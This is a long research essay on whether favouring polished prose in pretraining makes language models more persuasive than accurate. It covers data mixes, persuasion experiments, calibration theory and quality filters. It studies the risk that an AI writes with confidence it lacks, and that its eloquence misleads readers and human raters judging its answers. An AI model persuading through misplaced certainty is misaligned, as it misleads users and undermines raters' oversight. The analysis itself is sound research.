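# Does polished long-form prose in pretraining make language models more persuasive than accurate?

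## What the question asks and how its parts are measured

A large language model learns to write during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. It processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its internal weights to predict each next token better. Developers choose the text and can make some kinds count more than others. One kind they could emphasize is polished prose, meaning edited human writing with skilled style and rhetoric, such as books, essays and magazine journalism, whether or not it is true.

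A model pretrained on more polished long-form prose will probably write more smoothly. It might also become more persuasive, and its persuasiveness might improve more than its accuracy or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Human raters would then find it harder to judge the model, since they rely largely on reading its answers.

### From raw text to an assistant

Most companies keep the contents of their pretraining data secret, as Jia and Nagaraj note in *Cloze Encounters* (2025). One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, where Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data and recipe for every stage of a family of models. Their paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows where a preference for good writing could enter the process.

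The Olmo 3 pretraining mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. Ordinary web pages supply 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%, with mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest. The mix does not list novels, trade non-fiction or magazines as separate sources. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, threw out most of them using simple rules against spam, repetition and odd lengths, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. It set the share of each source and topic through data weighting, which means choosing how often the model sees each kind of text. To do this, it trained many very small models on different mixes, measured how well each one predicted the answers to a set of test tasks, and calculated which mix would have the best predicted average.

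The crudest way to increase a source's share of the training data is to repeat it. If a source makes up 2% of the available text and the developer includes it five times, its share rises to about 9%. Ettinger and colleagues varied repetition by quality within each web topic. In one of their examples, they drop the worst-scoring 40% of pages and include the best 5% seven times.

"Quality" in that sentence means the score given by a classifier that the team trained to recognise text resembling instruction-and-answer data, plain-language explanations from an online forum, and chatbot conversations, so an elegant essay could score badly. The test tasks that guided the mix covered question answering, mathematics and code, so nothing in the procedure directly rewarded literary style. Much of the research on "high-quality" pretraining data is likewise about text that helps models do well on benchmarks,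 whether or not it is well written.

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the response they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers can favour polished prose at this stage too. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 public-domain novels, training it to expand a prompt into a plan and the plan into the original book. They reported that its output moved away from assistant-style prose and towards literary writing. Raters who like good prose will have a similar effect, even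 if nobody plans it. Because an assistant can become polished and persuasive through post-training, those qualities are not by themselves evidence about pretraining.

### Anthropic and its books

Court records show that at least one leading developer, Anthropic, wanted books for their writing. Several authors sued the company, which makes the Claude models, for copying their work. In January 2023, one of its co-founders had theorized that books could teach models "how to write well" instead of mimicking "low quality internet speak", according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan*. Anthropic later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) dates this effort to early 2024.

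The fullest account is the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the summary judgment in *Bartz v. Anthropic* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's engineers put different subsets of books into the "data mixes" for different models and analysed the effects of using more, fewer or different books. The court found that the company came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly, above all for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". It added that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to pay for staff writers, engineers and extra rounds of training.

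That is good evidence of the company's motive, but weak evidence of how the books affected the model. The company had resisted putting into the record which books it used, and it had withdrawn a spreadsheet showing the composition of its mixes. The court's description also groups accurate writing with compelling writing, which this question needs to separate. The court wrote that customers wanted Claude to write "as accurately and as compellingly" as the authors, and it listed both well-curated facts and captivating stories among the books' attractions. A book can supply both, but whether a model picks up both equally is an empirical question.

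### Fluency, accuracy, persuasiveness and calibration

Fluency is how smoothly a text reads. Psychologists also use the word for the ease a reader feels in processing a text. Researchers can ask people, or another model, to rate it. During pretraining they more often watch perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text held back from training:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i )

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. Ettinger and colleagues use a related measure, bits-per-byte, which adds up the negative base-2 log probabilities of an answer's tokens and divides the total by the answer's length in bytes.

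Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency. It depends on which held-out text the model is tested on, so a model can do well on novels and badly on forum posts. It also reflects knowledge as well as style, since predicting the word after "the capital of Australia is" requires knowing the capital. A drop in perplexity on books could therefore come from learning how authors write or from learning what they know.

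Accuracy is the share of a model's answers or checkable claims that are true. Measuring it on a benchmark means counting correct answers, but in open conversation someone first has to find the claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a language model and professional fact-checkers to count and check 466,769 claims from political conversations. They call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Studies need to report accuracy and information density separately, because at 80% accuracy a model that makes 25 claims gets five wrong, while one that makes ten gets two wrong.

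Persuasiveness here means the change in people's stated opinions that a text or conversation causes. In the same experiments, UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. The persuasive effect is the average opinion afterwards among people the model tried to persuade, minus the average among people who had no persuasive conversation. If the first group ends at 58 on a 100-point scale and the second at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's answers drift even without persuasion when they are asked the same question twice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group also chatted with an AI, but on a neutral topic, so that the measured effect would exclude any change caused by chatting itself.

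Stated opinion is only what people report on a survey, but it seems to be a fair guide to which of two messages has the larger effect on behaviour. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes a meta-analysis of 317 studies in which the message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons.

Ratings of how convincing a text seems are a worse measure of persuasion than changes in readers' positions, but they are easy to collect, and many studies of AI persuasion rely on them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position. The usual defence of these ratings is that they correlate positively with attitudes. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive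 messages* put the correlation between perceived effectiveness and attitude at .41.

A correlation across readers, though, may not show which of two texts changes opinions more. Suppose three people read essay A, rate it 9, 7 and 5 for persuasiveness, and shift their opinions by 8, 5 and 2 points. Three others read essay B, rate it 8, 6 and 4, and shift by 9, 6 and 3. Across all six readers, the correlation between rating and shift is strong, about .88. Yet essay A has the higher average rating (7 against 6), while essay B has the larger average shift (6 points against 5). This is a serious problem for measuring the effect of polished prose, because polish could plausibly raise ratings without changing opinions.

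Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, all the answers fall in one bin and the error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If it then gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the overall error falls to 0.10, even though the model is just as overconfident on the first 100.

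Errors can be well above 20 points. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports errors on a test of truthfulness of 30 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 42 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, both older assistants. Its correction method reduced these errors to 6 and 17 points.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. If it guesses at yes-or-no questions, gets half of them right and reports 50% confidence each time, its ECE is zero. For that reason some researchers prefer the Brier score. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses it for four of its twelve benchmarks. For each question, the score adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each option and the outcome (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). These totals are then averaged over all the questions. If the 100 answers above came from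 two-option questions, the score would be 0.50. Lowering the model's confidence to 70% on every question, without changing any answers, would bring it down to 0.42. The score would fall further only if the model got more answers right, or was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Because the Brier score penalises both ignorance and misplaced confidence, it is a good overall measure, but it makes it hard to tell which of the two caused a poor result.

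A model's confidence can be measured from the probability it computes for each token or from its own statement, in words or numbers, of how sure it is. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews evidence that both are miscalibrated and that post-training alters stated confidence even where task performance improves. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. If so, stated confidence is the measure to examine for an influence of prose style, and it is also the only kind most readers see.

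### Style, length and factual content

"Polished prose" combines at least three properties. A good magazine article has a practised style, it is long, and an editor has probably checked its facts. Any of these could affect a reader or a model in training, and their effects could conflict.

The factual content of training text has a measurable effect separate from its style. Jia and Nagaraj tested models on 12,916 books, about half of them in a pirated collection that developers are thought to have trained on, by asking the models to fill in a missing character name. Access to the full text raised accuracy by roughly 21–23% for OpenAI's models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama. The gain was bigger for less popular books, presumably because summaries and discussions of famous ones are common on the web. This effect doesn't depend on fine writing, since a clumsy plot summary can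 teach a character's name as well as the novel can.

Length and content are harder to separate. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters in 2026, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. Once the researchers held the AI to human length and typing speed, its lead over specially coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. But shorter replies also have room for fewer facts, so the cap changed both length and content. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

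Style has several dimensions, and *Persuasion Index* (2026) divides rhetoric into ones that can be measured separately. In the collections of arguments it examined, personal pronouns, direct address and rhetorical questions did not reliably distinguish the more persuasive arguments. A test that isolates style would keep the facts and the word count fixed and change only the writing.

### The missing experiment

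As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the share of polished prose in pretraining and then measured both how much the model persuades people and how well calibrated it is. One of the nearest is *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which varied post-training rather than pretraining and measured attitude change after successive rounds. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive examples increased the attitude change a model produced by about 0.3 standard deviations, and a further round of preference training added nothing. The researchers did not preregister the study.

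The evidence on pretraining is mostly descriptive. Liu and colleagues compared 92 open models, with books as one of five categories of data, and found that models trained on a larger share of web text tended to be less truthful. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, automatically labeled storytelling features in 13 million passages from an open corpus and concluded that weighting whole sources is too coarse to control such features. This suggests that doubling the books in the training data would be a poor way to run the missing experiment, because the narrative content, topics and facts would change along with the style.

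What remains is to test the connections one at a time, on the closest experiments available:

- Text selection to fluency and knowledge: whether favouring polished text improves a model's writing more than it improves what the model knows.
- Text selection to calibration: whether the choice of pretraining text changes how well confidence matches correctness, and whether the change survives post-training.
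- Prose to persuasion: whether better writing moves opinions when length and facts stay the same.
- Prose to raters' errors: whether people who judge answers accept more false ones when the writing is good.

The worries about persuasion and about raters both depend on whether pretraining text shapes a model's style. The worry about persuasion also depends on whether style changes readers' opinions, and the worry about raters on whether raters mistake good writing for correctness. Calibration matters to both because readers would be somewhat protected from a model's eloquence if its output reliably marked uncertain claims.

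## The case that polished prose teaches a model to sound right

The strongest form of the worry about polished prose is that a language model could learn to write like a confident essayist without having the essayist's reasons for confidence. No single author has made the whole argument. It combines results from several papers, most of which are about other questions, such as why models make things up.

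The argument begins with the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for predicting what a writer would say next. A model that predicts well will express as much confidence as the text it learned from, whether or not that confidence is justified. Persuasive writers choose claims that serve their case and state them firmly. When a developer gives persuasive writing more weight, the model learns to choose and state claims the same way. But the model isn't trained on the notes, interviews and background reading the writers used to judge which claims they could defend.

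### Predicting text and telling the truth

Pretraining lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, which depends on how well the model predicts the writer's words, not on whether those words are true. If nine in ten of the texts that describe Napoleon's height call him short, the loss is lowest when the model gives "short" a probability of 0.9, even though he was about average height for his time.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the gap between prediction and truth with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a model that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones, because nobody can infer what a stranger ate.

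They went on to prove that good prediction forces a certain amount of invention. Leaving out some small terms, their bound is:

share of invented facts ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text − miscalibration

The bound covers arbitrary facts, which a model can't deduce from a general rule, and it assumes that the training text contains no errors. If half of these facts appear only once in the corpus, a well-calibrated model will invent about half of the ones it writes.

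Magazine features and narrative histories are full of details like what the senator ordered or who was standing by the door. Kalai and Vempala did not compare genres, but their result suggests that a model could learn from entirely honest journalism that good articles contain vivid details, and then make them up.

### Why a good predictor is calibrated to its text

"Miscalibration" in that bound is measured against what people write, whether or not it is true. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates about 1% of the time also appear, on average, in about 1% of naturally occurring text, and likewise for every other percentage.

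Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why low loss brings this kind of calibration. They multiply the probability of every response above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. As s moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between the total probability the model gives these responses and how often they occur in the training text. If there is a gap, some value of s would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to allow such a simple correction, training should already have made it by the end.

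Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this reasoning from strings of words to the meaning of answers. In their example, a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. If each question has two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60%, without changing any answers, reduces the loss to 0.673. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a given set of text exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss there. The rest of their argument is less formal and assumes that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn, and that a correction is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

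Their experiments support this. They asked models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Calibration often failed when models reasoned at length before answering mathematics questions, presumably because they could not predict what answer the reasoning would produce. Reinforcement learning could also make calibration fail.

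The theory applies only when the test questions resemble the text the model trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues think most tests meet this condition, since a web-sized corpus contains a fair amount of text like almost anything. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, and expect models to be miscalibrated on it. Its questions are ones on which popular writing is wrong, so a model can match its training text perfectly and still do badly.

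They also describe how to treat a corpus as a mixture of smaller distributions:

D = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + …

Here each D_k could be a kind of text, such as reference works or essays, and α_k is its share, which data weighting changes. A model can be calibrated on each kind separately if it can distinguish them. It would then answer as reference works do in one context and as essays do in another. If nothing in the question indicates the kind of text, the best prediction is a blend of the two, weighted by their shares.

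All of this applies best to short answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had pretrained models continue Wikipedia passages and short stories for up to 1,024 tokens. The models became increasingly uncertain about each next token as they wrote. Their loss on the human-written continuations stayed flat or fell slightly, so the growing uncertainty came from their own accumulating errors. The paper's fitted trend for these two kinds of text implies that a model ten times larger would have only about 11% less calibration error. A model that writes a whole essay may therefore drift away from the essays it learned from, in both its claims and its style.

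### Certainty without the evidence

Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* supplies the step from calibrated prediction to misplaced certainty. A model that imitates people will sometimes imitate someone who knows more than it does. An expert who already has a piece of information doesn't stop to ask for it, so the model doesn't ask either. It has to fill the gap with a guess, and then it acts as confidently as the expert who had the information. Gao's justification is one line of probability:

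P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the text and h is whatever the writer knew that is unavailable to the model. Sampling text from the left-hand side gives the same results as guessing h and then writing as though the guess were known to be correct.

A historian who has spent a year in the archives might write "The minister knew." A model that imitates this prose and gives the claim a 60% probability will write "The minister knew" in six samples out of ten and "The minister did not know" in the other four, sounding equally certain each time. With 50 samples, Nakkiran and colleagues could measure that 60% confidence and might well find the model perfectly calibrated. A reader with one sample sees only a flat assertion. The finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that calibration emerges from pretraining is therefore compatible with Gao's claim that imitation doesn't encourage calibration, because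 they measured confidence across many answers and Gao was describing the model's behavior in a single answer.

This seems to me a real problem, and it arises even if the historian never makes a mistake. Careful scholarship can cause it too, because scholars write "perhaps" where they are unsure, which may not be where the model is uncertain. A model that copies them will therefore put some of its hedges in the wrong places. Persuasive writing probably makes the problem worse because it gives the model fewer hedges to copy.

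That last step is the weakest in the argument. Neither Gao nor the calibration papers studied persuasive writing, and the claim that persuasive writers select and overstate rests on the everyday observation that people arguing for a policy tend to leave out studies that weaken their case. The claim fits opinion columns, polemics and much popular non-fiction, but it fits novels and memoirs much less well, and a developer who buys millions of books gets many of those. Whether models' stated confidence comes from persuasive texts is an empirical question.

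### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus of reference texts and essays covers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The reference texts give the true answer 90% of the time on all 100 questions. The essays do the same on 70, but on the other 30 the essayists share an error, and their essays give the false answer 90% of the time. The model matches the corpus exactly and always picks the likelier answer.

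If essays make up a share w of the text, the model's probability for the truth on those 30 questions is

0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × w = 0.9 − 0.8w

On the other 70 questions it is always 0.9. The results for four different shares are:

| Essays' share of the text | Probability of the truth on the 30 questions | Correct answers out of 100 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 100 | 0.85 |
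| 40% | 0.58 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 70 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 70 | 0.90 |

When essays make up 20% of the text, the model answers every question correctly with a mean confidence of 0.85, so it is underconfident. At 60%, it picks the false answer on all 30 disputed questions, and its overall accuracy falls to 0.70. Its mean confidence is 0.80, so it is overconfident. The model switches from the true answer to the false one on the disputed questions when essays reach 50% of the text.

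The model is perfectly calibrated to its corpus in every row. When it gives an answer a probability of 0.58, 58% of the text gives that answer. Its mean confidence is the same at 40% as at 60%, so a user who saw only mean confidence could not tell the model that gets everything right from the one that gets 30 questions wrong.

### Shared errors and scattered ones

The harm in this example depends on the essayists making the same mistakes. Suppose each essayist is wrong about a different set of 30 questions, chosen at random. The essays contain as many errors as before, but on any one question they now give the true answer 66% of the time. If essays make up 60% of the text, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.76 on every question and gets all 100 right. A larger share of essays would lower the model's confidence, which is already too low, but the model would still get all 100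 right even if it trained only on essays.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the same effect in a small but real model. They invented a large set of facts and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs from 100 such experts, and it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. This worked only when the model gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as inaccurate as a single expert. An earlier paper, *Transcendence* (2024), contains a proof for a similar case. If each expert is reliable on one subject and guesses at random on the others, a model that sticks closely enough to its most likely answers will beat every one of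 them.

The closest experiment on shared errors is in Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and all followed a single false rule in another. At 86 million parameters, the models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability against all possible random errors combined, and 49% against the false rule. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give it 50%. The models trained on random errors also solved more problems themselves, 53% compared with 36%, partly because the probability of a wrong answer was split among many different ones.

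When most solutions followed the false rule, the models usually preferred it. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. These results are less clear-cut than the invented example, in which a bare majority decides every question, but they point the same way. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for instance by changing every "France" to "Japan", and mixed them with an equal number of unaltered ones. The models again showed no preference for the truth. They did slightly prefer the correct answer to one false rule of a different design, for reasons he could not explain, so training may filter out some shared errors. The main contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but these are still small, and arithmetic is very different from essays.

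How often polished writers make the same errors is therefore crucial. Abreu and colleagues warn that people outside a field often have the same misconceptions about it, so a majority vote among them can be wrong. Essayists and magazine writers often write outside their own fields, and they read one another, so a good anecdote can circulate for decades after someone has debunked it.

It also matters which sources cover which questions. In the invented example, essays have the same share of the text on every question, which no real corpus would. Abreu and colleagues proved that for a model to outperform two sources of different expertise, the source that supplies more of the text on a question must tend to be the more accurate one on that question. Essays could make up 5% of a corpus and still supply most of its text about a famous scandal or a fashionable theory. A developer who wanted to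 avoid the harm would need to check their share topic by topic, because their overall share could be misleadingly low.

### Prompts written like essays

Keeping the share of essays low may not be enough, because a prompt can tell the model what kind of text it is in. The probability of an answer is then

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_k P(kind k | prompt) × P(answer | kind k, prompt)

If essays make up 20% of the text in the invented example, and a prompt's wording is 20 times as likely to occur in an essay as in a reference text, the probability that the text is an essay rises from 20% to 83%. The model then gives the false answer to the 30 disputed questions, with a confidence of 0.77. Overall, it gets 70 of the 100 questions right, with a mean confidence of 0.86. With a neutral prompt, it would get all 100 right, with a mean confidence of 0.85. If essays were only 2% of the text, the wording would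 have to be about 50 times as likely in an essay to produce the false answers, but this can happen at any share if the model has seen enough essays to learn what they say. Likewise, a prompt in the style of an encyclopedia could recover the true answers from a model trained mostly on essays.

There is decent evidence that models infer what kind of writer they are imitating. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group writers who tend to be truthful by common features such as a formal style, and answer as a member of whichever group the prompt suggests. Before Alpaca, an early assistant, had written any of its answer, they could use its internal activity to predict whether the answer would be truthful, though only moderately well. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness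 on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10%. Since the questions shared no facts, the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge.

Keeping track of sources is useful to a model because some documents are more reliable than others. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that two event mentions in the same news article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were spread at random. A model can also learn from explicit source labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address in front of it during training let the researchers later steer the model by putting a suitable address in front of a prompt.

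One experiment counts against the idea that style alone will make a model give the essayist's answer. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented biographies that gave conflicting facts about the same people in different styles. The model preferred the facts from newspaper-style texts to those from novel-style texts 64% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper-style facts 65% of the time. Its preference seemed to depend on how well each style had agreed with other text. When the researchers added training data in which most other texts agreed with the novel-style ones, the model began to prefer the novel-style facts. Novels are polished too, so the model had probably learned to favor a register that looks reliable rather than good writing.

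## The case that good writing carries knowledge and that later training matters more

The worry about polished prose rests on two assumptions: that writers can polish a text without making it any truer, and that the mix of text in pretraining still affects the finished assistant. There is a good case against each.

### Why polish and truth might go together

Most books and long magazine articles have an editor, and some have a fact-checker, so the most polished texts have often been checked the most. A long piece also has room for evidence and for the exceptions that a short post leaves out. Writers who revise for style have to reread their work, which gives them more chances to notice mistakes. If this generally holds, a developer who gives good writing extra weight also favors knowledge.

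The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2025) argues in *Good Writing* that revising prose to sound better also improves its ideas. When he was laying out his first book, he sometimes had to rewrite a section because it ran one line over the page, and he always liked the new version better. He argues that a writer who has to redo a passage won't accept a version that is less true, so any change in the ideas is an improvement. He adds that smooth prose is easier to reread, which helps him notice mistakes when he goes over some passages 50 or 100 times.

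Graham's evidence is his own experience, and his argument depends on the writer being honest enough to reject a revision that makes a passage less true. A lobbyist would instead reject revisions that make it less convincing, so revision should make the lobbyist's case tighter without making it truer. Graham accepts much of this. He writes that a skilled liar reasons well from a false premise, so good prose indicates internal consistency more than truth. He thinks the two converge if the writer is honest.

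That concession matters more for a language model than for a human reader, because an essay that reasons carefully from a false premise resembles the consistent false rule that Krestnikov's small models did not distinguish from the truth.

Graham also limits his claim to writing that develops ideas. He excludes textbooks, popular surveys and papers that report an experiment, because their ideas come from elsewhere and can be good even if the prose is bad. A model could learn many facts from those texts, so his argument gives a developer no reason to prefer essays.

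I think a more serious problem is that a model can produce polished prose with almost none of the effort a human writer needs. Good style is connected with truth through the rereading writers do before publication, but the model trains on the final text. Even if well-written books are truer than average, a model's well-written answers may not be.

### Fiction, advocacy and advertising

Fiction is the clearest case of polish without factual truth, and models have trained on a lot of it. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA were fiction. They compared two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus about 7,000 novels. They concluded that fiction's greatest contribution is the ability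 to invent plausible people.

That ability is useful in a story but harmful in a biography. Novels don't present their characters as real, though, and a model can distinguish novels from reference works if the prompt makes the genre clear. Fiction shows that polished prose isn't always factual, but it is probably not the genre most likely to mislead a model about the world.

Advocacy is more troubling because it makes claims about the real world in the same style as honest nonfiction, and every sentence may be true. Suppose four of ten studies found that a policy works and six found that it doesn't, and an opinion column accurately describes only the four. A fact-checker could pass the whole column, but a model that learned from many columns like it would still get the wrong idea of the evidence, even if the columns were better edited.

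Advertising may do less harm than expected, because quality filters can reject it for reasons unrelated to truth. In *DataMan*, a system for rating pretraining text, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used advertising copy as an example of repetitive writing with little information. A long sponsored article that reads like journalism would have neither fault, so it could still pass such a filter.

### Whether quality filters track factual reliability

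If polish and truth usually went together, the classifiers that developers use to find good text should give reliable sources higher scores than unreliable ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* with a reconstruction of the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low.

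The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the share of articles below any given score differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The filter would have been nearly useless for screening out unreliable news. But the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles, so the test probably understates any real difference.

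This is weaker evidence about good writing itself, because the filter was also bad at recognizing good writing. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, Gururangan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades. The scores varied far more with the exam question than with the grade. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and lower than fan fiction. Among opinion pieces from high-school newspapers, with topic held constant, those using first- or second-person pronouns scored about 5 percentage points lower, and those twice as long scored 9 points higher. The filter seems to have responded mostly to subject, length and formality.

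Later researchers have rated several qualities of a text separately, but some of their measures have misleading names. Peng and colleagues define "accuracy" as the absence of errors in grammar, reference and spelling. On that scale, the opening of F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *This Side of Paradise* scored 5 out of 5 and a misspelled story about a girl and her dog scored 2, although both are made up.

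Other studies separate style from content more carefully. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked a language model which of two texts had the more polished and beautiful style and, separately, which contained more facts and trivia. The two sets of judgments were not strongly correlated. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, report a closer relationship. They trained a small model to copy GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 web documents, and its scores for writing quality had these correlations with its other scores:

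| Other score | Correlation with writing quality |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 |
| Logic | 0.66 |
| Knowledge | 0.52 |
| Educational value | 0.17 |
| Practical helpfulness | 0.01 |

The figure for knowledge is the best support here for the idea that good writing carries knowledge, but none of the scores measures whether a document's claims are true. One model also produced all the scores, so good style could have raised a document's other scores. The figures also fit Graham's concession, since writing quality is more closely associated with coherence and logic than with knowledge.

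*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring truth. It scored 322 million educational web documents on factual accuracy, how engaging they were and how well they were organized, then kept those above the median on all three. 16.1% of documents qualified, compared with the 12.5% expected if the scores were unrelated and the 50% expected if all three ranked the documents identically. For normally distributed scores, this implies an average correlation of about 0.15.

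That is a weak relationship, though the true one could be stronger, because the documents had already passed an educational filter that would have removed many that were bad in every way. But a language model assigned the accuracy scores based on short excerpts, and a confident style could have influenced its judgments.

Style alone can get a page past a filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers meant to rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from 2 or lower to at least 3, the usual threshold. Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting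 can make a jumbled page clearer, but a page full of errors could benefit just as much.

Filtering seems to help models answer questions. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters improved most categories of question answering by 1–6%, even though they left less text to train on. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit of such filters to the removal of bad text, and describes cases where training on filtered web pages worked better than training on the high-quality examples themselves. Deleting garbled pages improves a corpus even if the remaining pages are not elegant. Developers can also select for reliability directly, and the survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one team that did so by including documents from the most reliable sources more often. Because style and accuracy are only loosely connected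 in these studies, that seems a better way to get accurate text than selecting for style.

### The case that post-training chooses the style

A developer could argue that the share of polished essays in the corpus hardly matters, even if the essays contain errors, as long as the model has seen some. A web-sized corpus also contains forum posts, contracts, sermons and encyclopedias, and a pretrained model can imitate all of them. Post-training and the prompt then determine which of these styles people see.

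The mathematics of RLHF gives this view some support. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If polished responses earn a reward higher by Δ than plain ones, then

final odds of polished prose = initial odds × exp(Δ/β)

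If Δ/β is 7, a model that starts out writing polished prose 1% of the time ends up doing so 92% of the time, and one that starts at 10% ends up at 99%, so the tenfold difference nearly disappears. If Δ/β is 3, the two models end up at 17% and 69%, so a large difference remains. A model that starts at zero stays at zero no matter how strong the reward is.

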